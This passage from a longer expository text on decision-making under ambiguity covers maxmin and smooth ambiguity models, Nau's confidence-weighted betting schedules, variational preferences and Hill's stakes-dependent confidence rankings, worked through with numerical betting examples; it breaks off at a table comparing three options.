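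However, both rules use only the ends of the range. In the example at the start of this section, 55 successes in 100 trials are about seven times as likely if the true probability is 0.55 as if it is 0.45, but the maxmin rule bases the decision to buy on 0.45 alone. The ends also depend on the confidence level, which is set by convention. A 99 percent confidence interval from the same data runs from about 0.42 to 0.68, which reduces the stake at a price of 0.40 from 83 dollars to 33.

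A 2003 draft by Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji gives a case in which α-maxmin looks perverse. There are four states of the world and four candidate distributions, each of which gives one state a probability of 0.7 and the others 0.1. One action yields 1, 2, 3 or 4 units of utility, depending on the state, and another yields 1, 1, 4 or 4. The first action's expected utility is 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 or 3.4, depending on which distribution is right, and the second's is either 1.6 or 3.4. Someone who dislikes ambiguity should prefer the first action, because its expected utility depends less on which distribution is right, but α-maxmin ranks the two as equal for every α.

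### The smooth model

The published paper, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposes a rule that uses all the candidate distributions. The agent gives each distribution a weight μ(P) according to how plausible she finds it, and values an action at

Σ μ(P) φ(E_P[u(f)]),

where φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility and only the mean of her belief matters. If φ bends downwards, she dislikes not knowing which expected utility is the right one. Suppose the unknown urn has either 25 or 75 red balls with equal probability, the prize is worth 1 unit of utility, and φ is the square root. A bet on red is then worth (√0.25 + √0.75)/2 = 0.683, compared with √0.50 = 0.707 for the known urn, so she makes Ellsberg's choice.

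This agent has no no-bet zone. For a very small bet, φ is practically a straight line over the range of possible results, so the agent averages over her belief and buys if its mean is above the price. The effect on larger bets is easiest to see with φ(y) = −e^(−θy), where a larger θ means more aversion to ambiguity. Write s for the standard deviation of her belief about p. When her edge is small and her utility is logarithmic, she stakes roughly the Kelly amount multiplied by

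r(1 − r)/(r(1 − r) + θs²).

The smooth model therefore gives approximately fractional Kelly, with a smaller fraction when her belief is more spread out. If θ is 25 and she has 1,000 dollars and considers probabilities of 0.45 and 0.65 equally likely, she stakes about 50 dollars at a price of 0.50 and about 11 dollars at 0.54. Both stakes are roughly half the Kelly amount.

In a similar calculation in the 2003 draft, an investor divides 1 dollar between a safe asset that returns 15 percent and an ambiguous one that either doubles her money or returns it unchanged. If she is neutral towards ambiguity, she puts 87 cents into the ambiguous asset. As her aversion to ambiguity increases, this falls to 66 cents, then 38, then 32, without ever jumping to zero. An investor who is neutral towards ambiguity but dislikes risk more could make the same choices, so a single portfolio is not enough to tell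 whether aversion to ambiguity or to risk explains it.

As θ grows without limit, the smooth model approaches the maxmin rule. With θ at 1,000, the bettor stakes less than 3 dollars at a price of 0.50. An observer would probably conclude that she had a no-bet zone, which makes it difficult to distinguish kinked from smooth models in experiments.

Klibanoff and colleagues derive the smooth model partly from preferences about bets on which distribution is right, and nobody can settle such a bet if the right distribution never comes to light. Denti and Pomatto (2022) later derived the model from preferences over ordinary actions alone, and studied the special case in which the agent believes that data could reveal the true distribution. Epstein and Schneider object to one of the model's implications. Suppose an ambiguous bet is worth 40 dollars to an agent, and a coin toss would give her either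 the bet or 40 dollars. They think the coin toss should also be worth 40 dollars, because it doesn't hedge anything. Under the maxmin rule it is, but under the smooth model an ambiguity-averse agent values it more highly. The next section covers models that keep the worst case but penalize implausible probabilities.

### Whether nature is an opponent

In the blog post *Knightian uncertainty*, Nate Soares rejects the maxmin rule. He argues that it makes an agent behave as if nature waited for her to choose and then settled the ambiguity against her. She keeps doing this no matter how often nature turns out to be harmless, while a Bayesian wins money on the bets she refuses. A Bayesian who does face an adversary can account for that and be just as defensive.

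Soares also denies that the rule makes people cautious. In his Game of Drawers, you face one of two boxes without knowing which, and must open either drawer A or drawer B.

| | Drawer A | Drawer B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,300 (average $3) | gain $2 |
| Box 2 | 99%: lose $1,000; 1%: gain $99,500 (average $5) | gain $10 |

An agent who applies the maxmin rule to dollars compares the lower averages, 3 dollars for drawer A and 2 dollars for drawer B. She opens drawer A, and 99 percent of the time she loses 1,000 dollars.

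The example shows that the maxmin rule doesn't protect against bad outcomes in general, but Gilboa and Schmeidler never claimed that it does. Their rule applies to utility, which already reflects the agent's attitude to risk. If she has 5,000 dollars and logarithmic utility, drawer A is a bad choice in both boxes, and she opens drawer B. Soares agrees that caution belongs in the utilities, and thinks nothing else is needed. He would refuse to pay 1 million dollars for a contract that pays 2,000,001 dollars if a coin lands heads, and would refuse the same contract on tails, but would buy both together. He doesn't need a range of probabilities to explain this, because losing a million dollars would hurt him more than winning a million would help.

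That explanation works for large sums, but no change in the value of the prize can explain Ellsberg's choices. Anyone who thinks those choices are reasonable needs something besides utility to account for them. Soares can reply that the choices are a mistake, and the disagreement is then about whether Ellsberg's subjects were right to stand by them.

His other example is a tennis match that has already taken place. The probability that Anabel won is now either 0 or 1, but you don't know which. If you put both values in your credal set, the lower probability is zero for each player, and you refuse to bet on either of them even at odds of a billion to one in your favour. Following Gilboa and Schmeidler's hedging axiom, you could let a coin choose the player, which gives you an even chance of winning, whoever won the match. But once the coin has landed you hold an ordinary bet on, say, Anabel,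 which is worthless to you under the maxmin rule, so you have to commit yourself to the bet before the toss.

Epstein and Schneider answer the charge of paranoia differently. They say the charge assumes that the credal set contains every logically possible probability, which the model doesn't require. Someone who knows nothing about an urn may still use the range from 1/3 to 2/3. They also describe a way to build a moderate set, in which the agent gives most of the weight to one estimate and lets the rest go to any probability. If she gives 80 percent of the weight to an estimate of 0.5625, her range is 0.45 to 0.65.

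This answer makes the set harder to interpret. Hill considers an agent who uses the range 0.40 to 0.60 for an urn about which she knows nothing. She may believe that extreme mixtures are unlikely, or she may tolerate uncertainty well, and her choices don't reveal which. In the maxmin model, if two agents have the same utility function, one is more averse to uncertainty exactly when her set contains the other's. The set therefore reflects both belief and attitude to uncertainty. Hill thinks this is a problem for public decisions such as climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and society the values. A range from a panel of experts might already include their own caution. The smooth model represents the two separately, with μ for belief and φ for attitude to uncertainty.

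Many refusals to bet may come from suspicion that the other side knows more, which is how Al-Najjar and Weinstein explain Ellsberg's results. One reader of Soares's post imagines someone who tosses a coin and looks at it without showing you the result. You think the probability of heads is one half, but you would be foolish to let him choose a side at even odds. A bettor who faces well-informed traders may likewise refuse to trade over a range of prices. She looks like a maxmin agent with a no-bet zone, but unlike that agent, she would start to bet if she learned that the other side knew no more than she did.

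## Imprecise belief as a schedule of prices and stakes

A bettor who suspects that the other side knows more can still offer to buy a few contracts at a price near her estimate and a larger number only at a lower price. Such a list of offers describes her belief in more detail than a single range of probabilities.

It also avoids having to pick a single range. Nau (1989), in *Decision Analysis with Indeterminate or Incoherent Probabilities*, points out that someone who puts a probability between 0.60 and 0.80 would presumably be more confident that it lies between 0.55 and 0.85, and might say with less confidence that it lies between 0.65 and 0.75. Nothing singles out one of these ranges as hers. Earlier theorists had proposed grading each possible probability by how reliable it seemed, but they had no good way to measure the grades. One of them, Freeling, complained of being unable to write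 down a function that assigned them, even after many months in the field. Nau instead lets the agent limit her stakes.

### Rates, weights and the cap

Nau gives the agent a fixed betting budget, the most she can afford to lose. The agent names one or more lower rates at which she will buy contracts and upper rates at which she will sell them. Each rate has a confidence weight c, the largest share of her budget she will risk at that rate.

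Measure money in units of her budget, and let E be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An agent who attaches weight c to a lower rate p agrees to accept the payoff

α(c/p)(E − p),

where an opponent chooses α between 0 and 1. In other words, she will buy up to c/p contracts at price p. If the event doesn't happen, she loses what she paid, which is at most c. For an upper rate q the payoff is

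β(c/(1 − q))(q − E),

so she sells up to c/(1 − q) contracts and again risks at most c. The opponent may combine several of her offers, but all the α's and β's together must not exceed 1. This cap also covers bets on different events, so an opponent who uses half of it on an election has half left for the weather.

Suppose the agent's budget is 100 dollars and she names lower rates of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 with weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.2.

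| Lower rate | Confidence weight | Most she will risk | Contracts she will buy | Opponent's probability when he takes the offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1 | $100 | 333 | below 0.24 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | $50 | 125 | 0.24 to 0.353 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | $20 | 40 | 0.353 to 0.50 |

Without the cap, an opponent who thought the event nearly impossible could sell her all 498 contracts for 170 dollars, which is more than she has. With the cap he has to choose. If his own probability is π, his expected gains from the three offers are, in dollars,

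100 − 333π, 50 − 125π and 20 − 40π.

The first two are each worth 20 dollars to him at π = 0.24. The second and third are each worth 5.88 dollars at about π = 0.353, and the third's value falls to zero at π = 0.50. A mixture of offers earns him a weighted average of these gains, so it can't beat the best single offer.

If the agent also names an upper rate of 0.60 with a weight of 0.2, she will sell up to 50 contracts at that price, and an opponent with a probability above 0.60 will buy them. An opponent whose probability is between 0.50 and 0.60 does not trade, so this agent has a no-bet zone too.

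### Learning from the opponent's choice

An opponent who thinks the probability is 0.20 would like to sell the first 40 contracts at 0.50 and the rest at lower prices, but he has to accept 0.30 for all 333. Nau (1999), in *The Aggregation of Imprecise Probabilities*, justifies these terms with de Finetti's worry that people who accept a bet may have better information than the person who offered it. The agent's schedule fixes in advance how she will respond to what the opponent's choice reveals about his probability. When he sells at 0.30, she learns that he puts the probability below 0.24. She is still willing to buy at 0.30, so 0.30 is a lower bound on her own probability given this news. Likewise, 0.40 is a lower bound given that his probability is between 0.24 and 0.353.

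Nau's agent, unlike the Kelly bettors in the market model, allows for what she would learn from a trade, and the gaps between her rates show how far she would move her probability towards that of an opponent who disagreed. But she can infer his probability from the trade he chooses only if he maximizes expected profit. A cautious opponent with a probability of 0.20 might prefer to sell 125 contracts at 0.40, which would lead her to overestimate his probability.

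Nau summarizes the whole schedule by the opponent's Bayes risk function. In statistics, the Bayes risk is the smallest expected loss that a decision maker can achieve given a probability. Nau defines the opponent's loss as the agent's budget minus his gain, so that, as a share of the budget, his Bayes risk is

R(π) = 1 − G(π),

where G(π) is his largest expected gain, also as a share of the budget. In the example, R rises from 0 at π = 0 to 0.80 at 0.24, 0.94 at 0.353 and 1 at 0.50. It stays at 1 up to the lowest upper rate and then falls. Each straight stretch of the graph belongs to one offer.

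The graph shows, for each probability, how much an opponent who held it could expect to win from the agent. Nau warns against reading it as a probability distribution over the true probability, although it looks like one. Cutting the graph at different heights gives nested ranges, similar to the nested sets in Hill's theory of confidence. Nau interprets each cut as an entry fee the agent charges an opponent to bet. If the fee is 10 dollars, the opponent sells to the agent only if his probability is below 0.32. If the fee is 20 dollars, he sells only if it is below 0.24.

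The fee also measures how well the schedule supports a decision. Suppose the couple planning a wedding have the three lower rates for rain in the table. The indoor venue is better if the probability of rain is above 1/3, and an opponent who put that probability at exactly 1/3 would expect to win $8.33 from them. They could justify the outdoor venue only by qualifying their stated beliefs with a fee of at least $8.33, while the indoor venue needs no fee. Nau proposes ranking decisions by the fee each needs.

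In Nau's example, with six decisions and three states of the world, two decisions tied at zero. Adding three precise estimates with weights of only 0.1 broke the tie, with fees of 0.002 and 0.017 of the budget, even though the new estimates slightly contradicted one another. Nau accepts that several decisions often remain, because forcing a single answer from indeterminate beliefs would be arbitrary.

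### The assumption that changes

De Finetti's method assumes that every contract has a fair price at which the agent will either buy or sell, that any sum or multiple of acceptable bets is acceptable, and that she never accepts a sure loss. Theories with separate buying and selling prices drop the first assumption. Nau also weakens the second, so that she need only accept weighted averages of bets she already accepts. She can then buy 40 contracts at 0.50 and refuse to buy 80. In a 1992 article, Nau derives the same kind of schedule from axioms about preferences that use a weaker form of transitivity and don't require her to be able to compare every pair of actions.

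A new form of the Dutch book theorem still holds. The agent avoids a sure loss if and only if R reaches 1 at some probability, because an opponent with that probability would decline all her bets.

Other rules of probability also have counterparts. If two events cannot both happen and she has lower rates p₁ and p₂ for them, with weights c₁ and c₂, then she must accept a lower rate of p₁ + p₂ for "one or the other", with a weight c given by

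(p₁ + p₂)/c = p₁/c₁ + p₂/c₂.

For two horses with rates of 0.20 and 0.30 and weights of 0.5 and 0.2, the combined rate is 0.50 and its weight is 0.26.

Nau defends using precise weights with imprecise probabilities by arguing that each earlier step let the theory describe new behaviour. Ranges of probabilities allow an agent to decline both sides of a bet, and weights allow her to bet different amounts at different prices. It is not obvious what further behaviour imprecise weights would describe.

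### Pooling several experts

According to a theorem reviewed by Genest and Zidek in 1986, any method of combining experts' ordinary probabilities must either override the experts when they agree or violate the usual rules for updating on evidence. If the experts give ranges instead, keeping only the probabilities that all of them allow may leave none, and keeping every probability that any of them allows gives a range that widens with each new expert.

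Another method uses budgets to limit each expert's bets. If bets had no stated limits, an opponent would deal only with the expert who offered the best price, and the other opinions would have no effect. With limits, he bets against every expert from whom he expects a profit, and his total gain is the sum of the separate gains. The group's Bayes risk function is therefore the average of the experts' functions, weighted by their budgets. The opponent can't tell from the bets on offer whether he faces one expert or many. Nau shows that this average keeps any opinion the experts share and follows the rules for updating, so the theorem's dilemma no longer arises.

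The experts may contradict each other. Suppose one has the 100-dollar schedule above, and another, also with 100 dollars, will sell up to 40 contracts at 0.40. The opponent buys 40 contracts from the second expert for 16 dollars, sells them to the first for 20, and keeps 4 dollars whatever happens. This is 2 percent of the experts' combined budget, and the group's Bayes risk function peaks at 0.98 instead of 1. Nau uses this shortfall from 1 as a measure of incoherence. In a similar example of Nau's, with an upper rate of 0.40 from one expert and a lower rate of 0.50 from another, the shortfall is 5 percent. If the two experts accepted bets of any size at these prices, the opponent's sure profit would have no limit.

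Nau's other method is to let the experts bet with one another first. Suppose one expert will buy at 0.20 and sell at 0.30, and another will buy at 0.40 and sell at 0.50. They can trade at any price between 0.30 and 0.40. As the bets accumulate, each expert becomes more exposed, so the first expert's selling price rises and the second's buying price falls. If their utility functions are exponential, with risk tolerances of 10,000 and 20,000 dollars, the two prices meet at 0.365. That is nearer the second expert's starting price, because the price of the expert with the higher risk tolerance moves more slowly. The prices can move without either expert changing their mind about the event, so risk aversion is another possible reason why a person's price depends on the quantity.

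### Prices that fall with quantity

The agent with a budget of 100 dollars must accept any weighted average of her three offers, which determines the most she will pay for any number of contracts.

| Contracts | Most she will pay | Price per contract |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | $20.00 | 0.50 |
| 80 | $34.12 | 0.43 |
| 125 | $50.00 | 0.40 |
| 200 | $68.00 | 0.34 |
| 333 | $100.00 | 0.30 |
| 500 | $100.00 | 0.20 |

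She pays 50 cents for each of the first 40 contracts, 35.3 cents for each of the next 85, 24 cents for each of the next 208, and nothing for any beyond those. The opponent switches from one offer to the next at 35.3 cents and again at 24 cents, because he sells the extra contracts when they are worth less to him than she will pay for them.

De Finetti called the price that an agent puts on an uncertain amount its prevision, and a lower prevision is the highest price at which she will buy. The standard theory, due to Peter Walley, requires this price to be proportional to the quantity. Somebody who will pay 50 cents for one contract must therefore pay 50,000 dollars for 100,000 of them. Pelessoni and Vicig, in *Convex Imprecise Previsions*, drop this requirement. Walley tests an agent's prices for consistency by combining bets of every size, while Pelessoni and Vicig combine them only with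 weights that add up to 1. They call prices that pass this weaker test convex. If the agent also pays nothing for a bet that never pays anything, the prices are centered convex, and nobody can then inflict a sure loss on her. For such prices,

P(λX) ≤ λP(X) when λ > 1,

where P(X) is the most she will pay for the uncertain amount X. Pelessoni and Vicig give two practical reasons for wanting this freedom. The agent may be averse to risk, and somebody who has to sell a large investment quickly may get less per unit than for a small one.

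They also prove a theorem that compares these prices with worst-case reasoning. In Walley's theory, the price of X is its lowest expected value over a credal set. Centered convex prices have the form

P(X) = min over Q of {E_Q[X] + α(Q)},

where the penalty α(Q) is never negative and is zero for at least one distribution Q. If it is zero for all of them, the formula reduces to Walley's. The penalty makes a distribution look less bad than it otherwise would, so an implausible distribution determines the price only when a lot depends on it.

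For Nau's agent, the penalty on a probability is the opponent's largest expected gain at that probability. At a probability of 0.40, for example, 125 contracts are worth 50 dollars on average and the penalty is 4 dollars, for a total of 54. At 0.30, they are worth 37.50 and the penalty is 12.50, for a total of 50. At 0.10, they are worth 12.50 and the penalty is 66.67, for a total of 79.17. The minimum total is 50 dollars, as in the table. Nau's condition for avoiding a sure loss, that R reaches 1 somewhere, is equivalent to some penalty being zero. For the two experts who contradicted each other, the smallest penalty is 4 dollars, so together they will in effect pay 4 dollars for nothing.

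Not every cautious adjustment works this way. Pelessoni and Vicig describe an assessor who asks several experts for a price, subtracts a margin from each to reflect distrust, and uses the lowest result. If an expert values a contract at 3 cents and the assessor subtracts 5, the assessor will demand 2 cents to accept a contract that cannot lose money.

Other theories drop more of Walley's rules. *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions* (2016) studies several weaker tests of consistency, without recommending them over Walley's. Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear Desirability Theory*, replace the rules for adding and rescaling acceptable bets with any logically consistent rule for what follows from accepting them. In one of their examples, an agent can add acceptable bets but not shrink them, and in another she can rescale them but not add them. The drawback is that one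 cannot, in general, separate an agent's uncertainty from the value she puts on money.

### Deriving the proportional rule

Nau's agent has a few offers, so she buys 40, 125 or 333 contracts depending on the market price. A smoother penalty removes these steps and gives the proportional rule.

Suppose an agent with a best estimate of p̂ considers buying x contracts at price r. She takes every probability p seriously, but to a degree that falls with its distance from p̂, so she adds a penalty of (κ/2)(p − p̂)² dollars to her expected profit at p. Her worst case is then worth

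V(x) = min over p of {x(p − r) + (κ/2)(p − p̂)²}.

Setting the derivative with respect to p to zero gives x + κ(p − p̂) = 0, so the worst case is at

p = p̂ − x/κ.

The more contracts she buys, the lower the probability she has to guard against. Putting this value back into the formula gives

V(x) = x(p̂ − r) − x²/(2κ),

which is highest at

x = κ(p̂ − r).

This is the proportional rule. It is best for her to buy until the worst-case probability equals the price, because at that probability another contract would bring no expected profit. When she sells, the worst case is a probability above p̂.

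A bettor with κ = 1,000 and an estimate of 0.26 buys 60 contracts at a price of 0.20. By her estimate she expects to gain 3.60 dollars, but her penalized worst case is worth 1.80 dollars. The penalty is at most 1 dollar for probabilities between 0.215 and 0.305, and at most 4 dollars between 0.17 and 0.35. A bettor with the same estimate but κ = 200 buys only 12 contracts, and her penalty is at most 1 dollar between 0.16 and 0.36. Here κ reflects both a bettor's budget and how firmly she holds her estimate, so proportional betting can express degrees of imprecision.

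The penalty is also what an opponent with probability π expects to gain if the bettor accepts the least favourable terms she can tolerate for every quantity. He sells her κ(p̂ − π) contracts at an average price halfway between p̂ and π, for an expected gain of (κ/2)(π − p̂)². Once the event is settled, his actual gain is κ/2 times the amount by which her Brier score exceeds his. This is the earlier bet between two friends at twice the size.

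The fixed ranges of the maxmin rule also fit this scheme. If the penalty is zero from p̂ − d to p̂ + d and then grows as κ/2 times the squared distance from that range, the agent makes no bet at prices inside it. At lower prices she buys κ(p̂ − r − d) contracts, which has the same form as worst-case Kelly betting. Under the pure proportional rule, she bets at every price except p̂, because the penalty is zero only there.

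The derivation assumes that the bettor doesn't mind risk as such, and it gives a bet proportional to her edge because the penalty was chosen to be quadratic. It therefore doesn't prove that somebody with imprecise beliefs should bet this way.

### Long shots and other penalties

Because probabilities can't be negative, the formula p̂x − x²/(2κ) applies only up to x = κp̂ contracts, where the worst-case probability reaches zero. For the bettor with κ = 1,000 and p̂ = 0.26, this limit is 260 contracts. She will pay up to 33.80 dollars for them, and no more than that for any larger number. Past the limit, the formula would have her pay only 24 dollars for 400 contracts and nothing for 520, although more contracts can never be worse for her. The formula for selling fails in the same way beyond κ(1 − p̂) contracts, where the worst-case probability reaches 1. At any price between 0 and 1, however,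 the proportional rule keeps her within both limits.

The formula p̂x − x²/(2κ) is an example of mean-variance preferences, which subtract a multiple of the variance from the expected payoff and are standard in finance. Maccheroni, Marinacci and colleagues (2004), in *Portfolio Selection with Monotone Mean-Variance Preferences*, show how such preferences go wrong. If four outcomes are equally likely, an investor who subtracts the full variance prefers payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 to payoffs of 1, 2, 3 and 5. Their repair is to take a worst case over genuine probability distributions, with a penalty based on the Gini index, a measure of concentration. For a single event, it reduces to (κ/2)(p − p̂)² with

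κ = 1/(θp̂(1 − p̂)),

where θ measures aversion to uncertainty. In one of their examples, an investor chooses between cash and an asset whose best possible return rises from 5 percent to 200 percent while its other returns stay the same. The ordinary mean-variance investor cuts her holding from 2.08 times her wealth to 0.06. The repaired version cuts it to 1.84 and no further, because the worst-case distribution eventually gives the best return a probability of zero.

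All these rules belong to a family called variational preferences. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, describe an agent who values an action f at

min over p of {E_p[u(f)] + c(p)}.

The function u reflects her attitude to risk, and the penalty c reflects her attitude to ambiguity. The maxmin rule is the case where c is zero for the distributions in her credal set and infinite for all others. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent introduced multiplier preferences, where c is a multiple of relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Strzalecki gives axioms for that case and shows how to measure the multiple from an agent's choices.

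If payoffs are in dollars, each smooth penalty on p gives its own rule for bet size. The table compares three of these rules, with constants (κ = 1,000, λ = 250 and wealth W = $250) that make them agree for small edges at a price of one half. L(p) is the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)).

| Penalty on p | Contracts bought | p̂ = 0.56, r = 0.50 | p̂ = 0.26, r = 0.20 | p̂ = 0.02, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
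| (κ/2)(p − p̂)² | κ(p̂ − r) | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| λ[p ln(p/p̂) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))] | λ[L(p̂) − L(r)] | 60 | 85 | 176 |
| W[p̂ ln(p̂/p) + (1 − p̂) ln((1 − p̂)/(1 − p))] | W(p̂ − r)/(r(1 − r)) | 60 | 94 | 253 |

The second row is the multiplier rule and the third is exactly the Kelly rule. The Kelly penalty is her wealth times the expected extra logarithmic penalty for stating p when p̂ is correct. It grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1, so a Kelly bettor never guards against the event being impossible.

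With the quadratic penalty and a constant κ, a probability of zero carries a penalty of only 20 cents when p̂ is 0.02. The bettor will therefore never spend more than 20 cents on the contract, even though she thinks it is worth twice its price. The Gini version does better because its κ grows as p̂ approaches 0 or 1. With θ = 0.004, which makes κ equal to 1,000 at p̂ = 0.50, she buys 128 contracts in the last column. The proportional rule with a constant κ therefore models graded imprecision reasonably well for events of middling probability but poorly for long shots.

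For any bettor who buys fewer contracts as the price rises, we can find a penalty that fits her purchases. Her purchases alone therefore can't show that her belief is imprecise.

When u is linear in money, a variational agent's bets don't depend on her wealth, because a sure gain of 10,000 dollars adds the same amount to every expected value and doesn't change which case is worst. Fabbri, Principi and Stanca (2024), in *Absolute and Relative Ambiguity Attitudes*, cite conflicting experimental evidence that people tolerate ambiguity better as they become better off. They respond by letting the penalty depend on the action the agent is evaluating.

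## Asking for more confidence when more is at stake

Nau's agent risks less of her budget at the betting rates she is less sure of. Hill (2018), in *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making*, defends a similar rule for decisions in general, under which an agent must have more confidence in a belief before relying on it when more is at stake. Hill considers it pedantic to demand strong evidence before a trivial choice, and irresponsible to stake many lives on a hunch.

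Suppose two urns hold black and white balls. You have drawn a ball from one of them a million times, putting it back each time, and half the draws were black. You know nothing about the mix in the other. If you had to name a single probability of black, you would probably say one half for both urns, but you would be surer of it for the sampled urn. You might not care which urn you bet on with one dollar at stake, but Hill thinks you could reasonably insist on the sampled one with a billion dollars at stake.

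### Confidence rankings and cautiousness coefficients

Hill's model replaces the single credal set with a nested family of credal sets, called a confidence ranking. The agent holds a judgement at a given level of confidence if it is true of every distribution in that level's set. Larger sets represent more confidence because fewer judgements are true of every distribution in them. For the unsampled urn, the smallest set might contain only 0.50, a larger one the range from 0.25 to 0.75, and the largest every probability from 0 to 1. The agent is more confident that the probability of black is at least 0.25 than that it is exactly 0.50. For the sampled urn, she would still judge the probability to be 0.50 at any reasonable level of confidence.

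The cautiousness coefficient, D, is a function that picks a set from the ranking for each decision, with larger sets for higher stakes. The agent also needs a rule for choosing with the set. In Hill's main example this is the maxmin rule, so an action f is worth

min over p in D(f) of E_p[u(f)].

If D picks the same set for every decision, this is the ordinary maxmin rule.

The stakes can also determine which confidence interval to use. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, suggests, say, 90 percent intervals when little is at stake and 99 percent intervals when a lot is. After 55 successes in 100 trials, the lower ends of these intervals are 0.47 and 0.42, so the agent would buy a few contracts at a price of 0.45 but refuse a large number.

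### The factory and the crops

Hill's 2013 article begins with a regional governor who must decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes could damage nearby maize fields. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor thinks a probability of at most 1 in 100,000 represents their opinions well, and approves the factory. The project falls through, and someone proposes growing genetically modified maize on the same land. Its pollen could reach ordinary maize, with the same probability because this depends on the same weather. But the benefits and the possible harm are a thousand times larger, and the governor is no longer comfortable relying on the estimate.

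In a numerical version of the example, an urn holds a million balls. At least 990,000 are blue and at least one is red. The governor's advisers estimate that at most ten are red, but they have not counted. The factory corresponds to a bet that wins $10,000 on blue and loses $1 million on red. The crops correspond to a bet that wins $10 million on blue and loses $1 billion on red.

| Highest probability of red | Value of the factory bet | Value of the crop bet |
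|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 (advisers' estimate) | $9,989.90 | $9,989,900 |
| 0.01 (certain knowledge) | −$100 | −$100,000 |

A governor who trusts the advisers when deciding about the factory, but relies only on what is certain when deciding about the crops, accepts the smaller bet and rejects the larger. Neither an expected utility maximizer nor an ordinary maxmin agent can do this, because the crop bet is the factory bet multiplied by a thousand.

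If the amounts were money, the governor's caution could have a simpler explanation, since losing a billion dollars may be more than a thousand times as bad as losing a million. Hill's argument therefore needs the amounts to be units of utility, but this makes the example harder to judge, because few people have a clear idea of a harm exactly a thousand times worse than another. The governor might also hesitate because high stakes make it worth getting a better estimate, which a Bayesian would do too. Hill's rule is needed only for the caution that remains when nobody can improve the estimate.

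Hill's axioms allow an agent to become more cautious only as the stakes rise. An agent who prefers a possible loss of 1,000 dollars to a certain loss of 250 must also prefer a possible loss of 50 to a certain loss of 12.50. But she may take the risk at the lower amounts and refuse it at the higher ones.

### A worked bet

Suppose an agent's probability range for an event is 0.55 to 0.65 when she can lose at most $10, 0.45 to 0.70 when she can lose up to $1,000, and 0.30 to 0.85 when she can lose more. She cares only about expected profit and judges each purchase by the lowest probability in the range. The table shows her worst-case expected profit from spending three amounts.

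| Price | Spending $10 | Spending $1,000 | Spending $5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $1 | −$100 | −$2,000 |
| 0.40 | $3.75 | $125 | −$1,250 |
| 0.25 | $12 | $800 | $1,000 |

At a price of 0.50, she buys 20 contracts for 10 dollars. At 0.40, she buys 2,500 contracts for 1,000 dollars. At 0.25, the price is below even her lowest probability, so she never expects a loss. She would still rather spend 1,000 dollars than 3,000, because spending 3,000 would earn her only 600 in the worst case. She spends more than 1,000 only if she can afford more than 4,000, and then she spends all she has. A worst-case Kelly bettor with 10,000 dollars and the same ranges would buy 20, 2,083 and 4,000 contracts at the three prices.

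The gap between 1,000 and 4,000 dollars exists because the lowest probability jumps from 0.45 down to 0.30. Hill's axioms exclude such jumps by requiring the sets to grow continuously. For example, the lowest probability could start at the agent's best estimate p̂ and fall by 1/(2κ) with every contract she buys. In the worst case, x contracts bought at price r are then worth x(p̂ − x/(2κ) − r). The quadratic penalty in the previous section gives the same value, so Hill's rule can also produce the proportional rule. With κ = 1,000 and an estimate of 0.60, the agent buys 100 contracts at a price of 0.50 and evaluates them at a probability of 0.55.

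### From epistemic reliability to confidence

Gärdenfors and Sahlin proposed an earlier version of the idea in *Unreliable probabilities, risk taking, and decision making* (1982). They give every probability distribution a degree of epistemic reliability. The agent discards the distributions whose reliability is below some threshold, then applies the maxmin rule to the rest. A higher threshold leaves fewer distributions and usually leads to a bolder choice, but it increases the risk that the agent has discarded the correct one. Lowering the threshold step by step gives nested sets of distributions, which form a confidence ranking.

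Gärdenfors and Sahlin did not formally model how the threshold depends on the decision, and Hill added the cautiousness coefficient to do this. Hill also dropped the numerical degrees and kept only the order. An expert can then say that she is more confident that one event's probability is above 0.5 than that another's is below 0.3, without saying how much more. Nau's confidence weights are also numerical, and Hill points out that they do not separate the agent's confidence from her willingness to act on it.

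### When the agent has no preference

In Hill (2016), *Incomplete preferences and confidence*, the agent may be unable to rank two options. She prefers one only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set that D picks for that pair.

Suppose a bettor has seen 15 draws from an urn, 9 of them black. A bet that wins 15 dollars on black and loses 10 on white is favourable if the probability of black is above 0.40. A statistical test rejects 0.40 in favour of a higher figure at the 10 percent level, but not at the 5 percent level. With so little at stake, she may accept the 10 percent level and prefer the bet to nothing. If the amounts were 1.5 million and 1 million dollars, she might require the 5 percent level and so have no preference.

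An agent with no preference can keep what she has or postpone the decision. If she must choose at once, she can respect confidence, using only the judgements she holds firmly enough for the stakes, or go on hunches, using everything she believes. Suppose the agent in the worked bet must buy or sell 1,000 contracts at 0.59. If she respects confidence, her probabilities range from 0.45 to 0.70. Her worst-case expected loss is $140 if she buys and $110 if she sells, so she sells. If she goes on hunches, her probabilities range from 0.55 to 0.65. Her worst-case expected loss is then $40 if she buys and $60 if she sells, so she buys.

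### What counts as the stakes

Hill's rule gives little guidance until someone defines the stakes, and Hill deliberately leaves the definition open. The 2013 model uses the worst result an action could have. The 2016 article lists alternatives, such as the best possible result or the largest difference the choice could make to the result. The 2018 article measures a bet's stakes by its payout. With that measure, the agent in the worked bet would buy 10 contracts instead of 20 at a price of 0.50, and 1,000 instead of 2,500 at 0.40.

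When someone already faces a large risk, the largest difference a bet can make is a better measure of its stakes than the worst possible result. A farmer with an uninsured barn could lose 200,000 dollars in a fire whether or not she bets, so judging by the worst possible result would make even a 5-dollar bet a high-stakes decision.

But measuring stakes separately for each pair of options can make preferences go round in a circle. In an example of Hill's, an agent's best estimate of an event's probability is 0.60, and her range widens as the possible loss grows. She compares three options:

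| Option | If the event happens | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| A | gain 500 | gain 500 |
| B | gain 4,100 | lose 2,000 |
| C | gain 1,000 | nothing |

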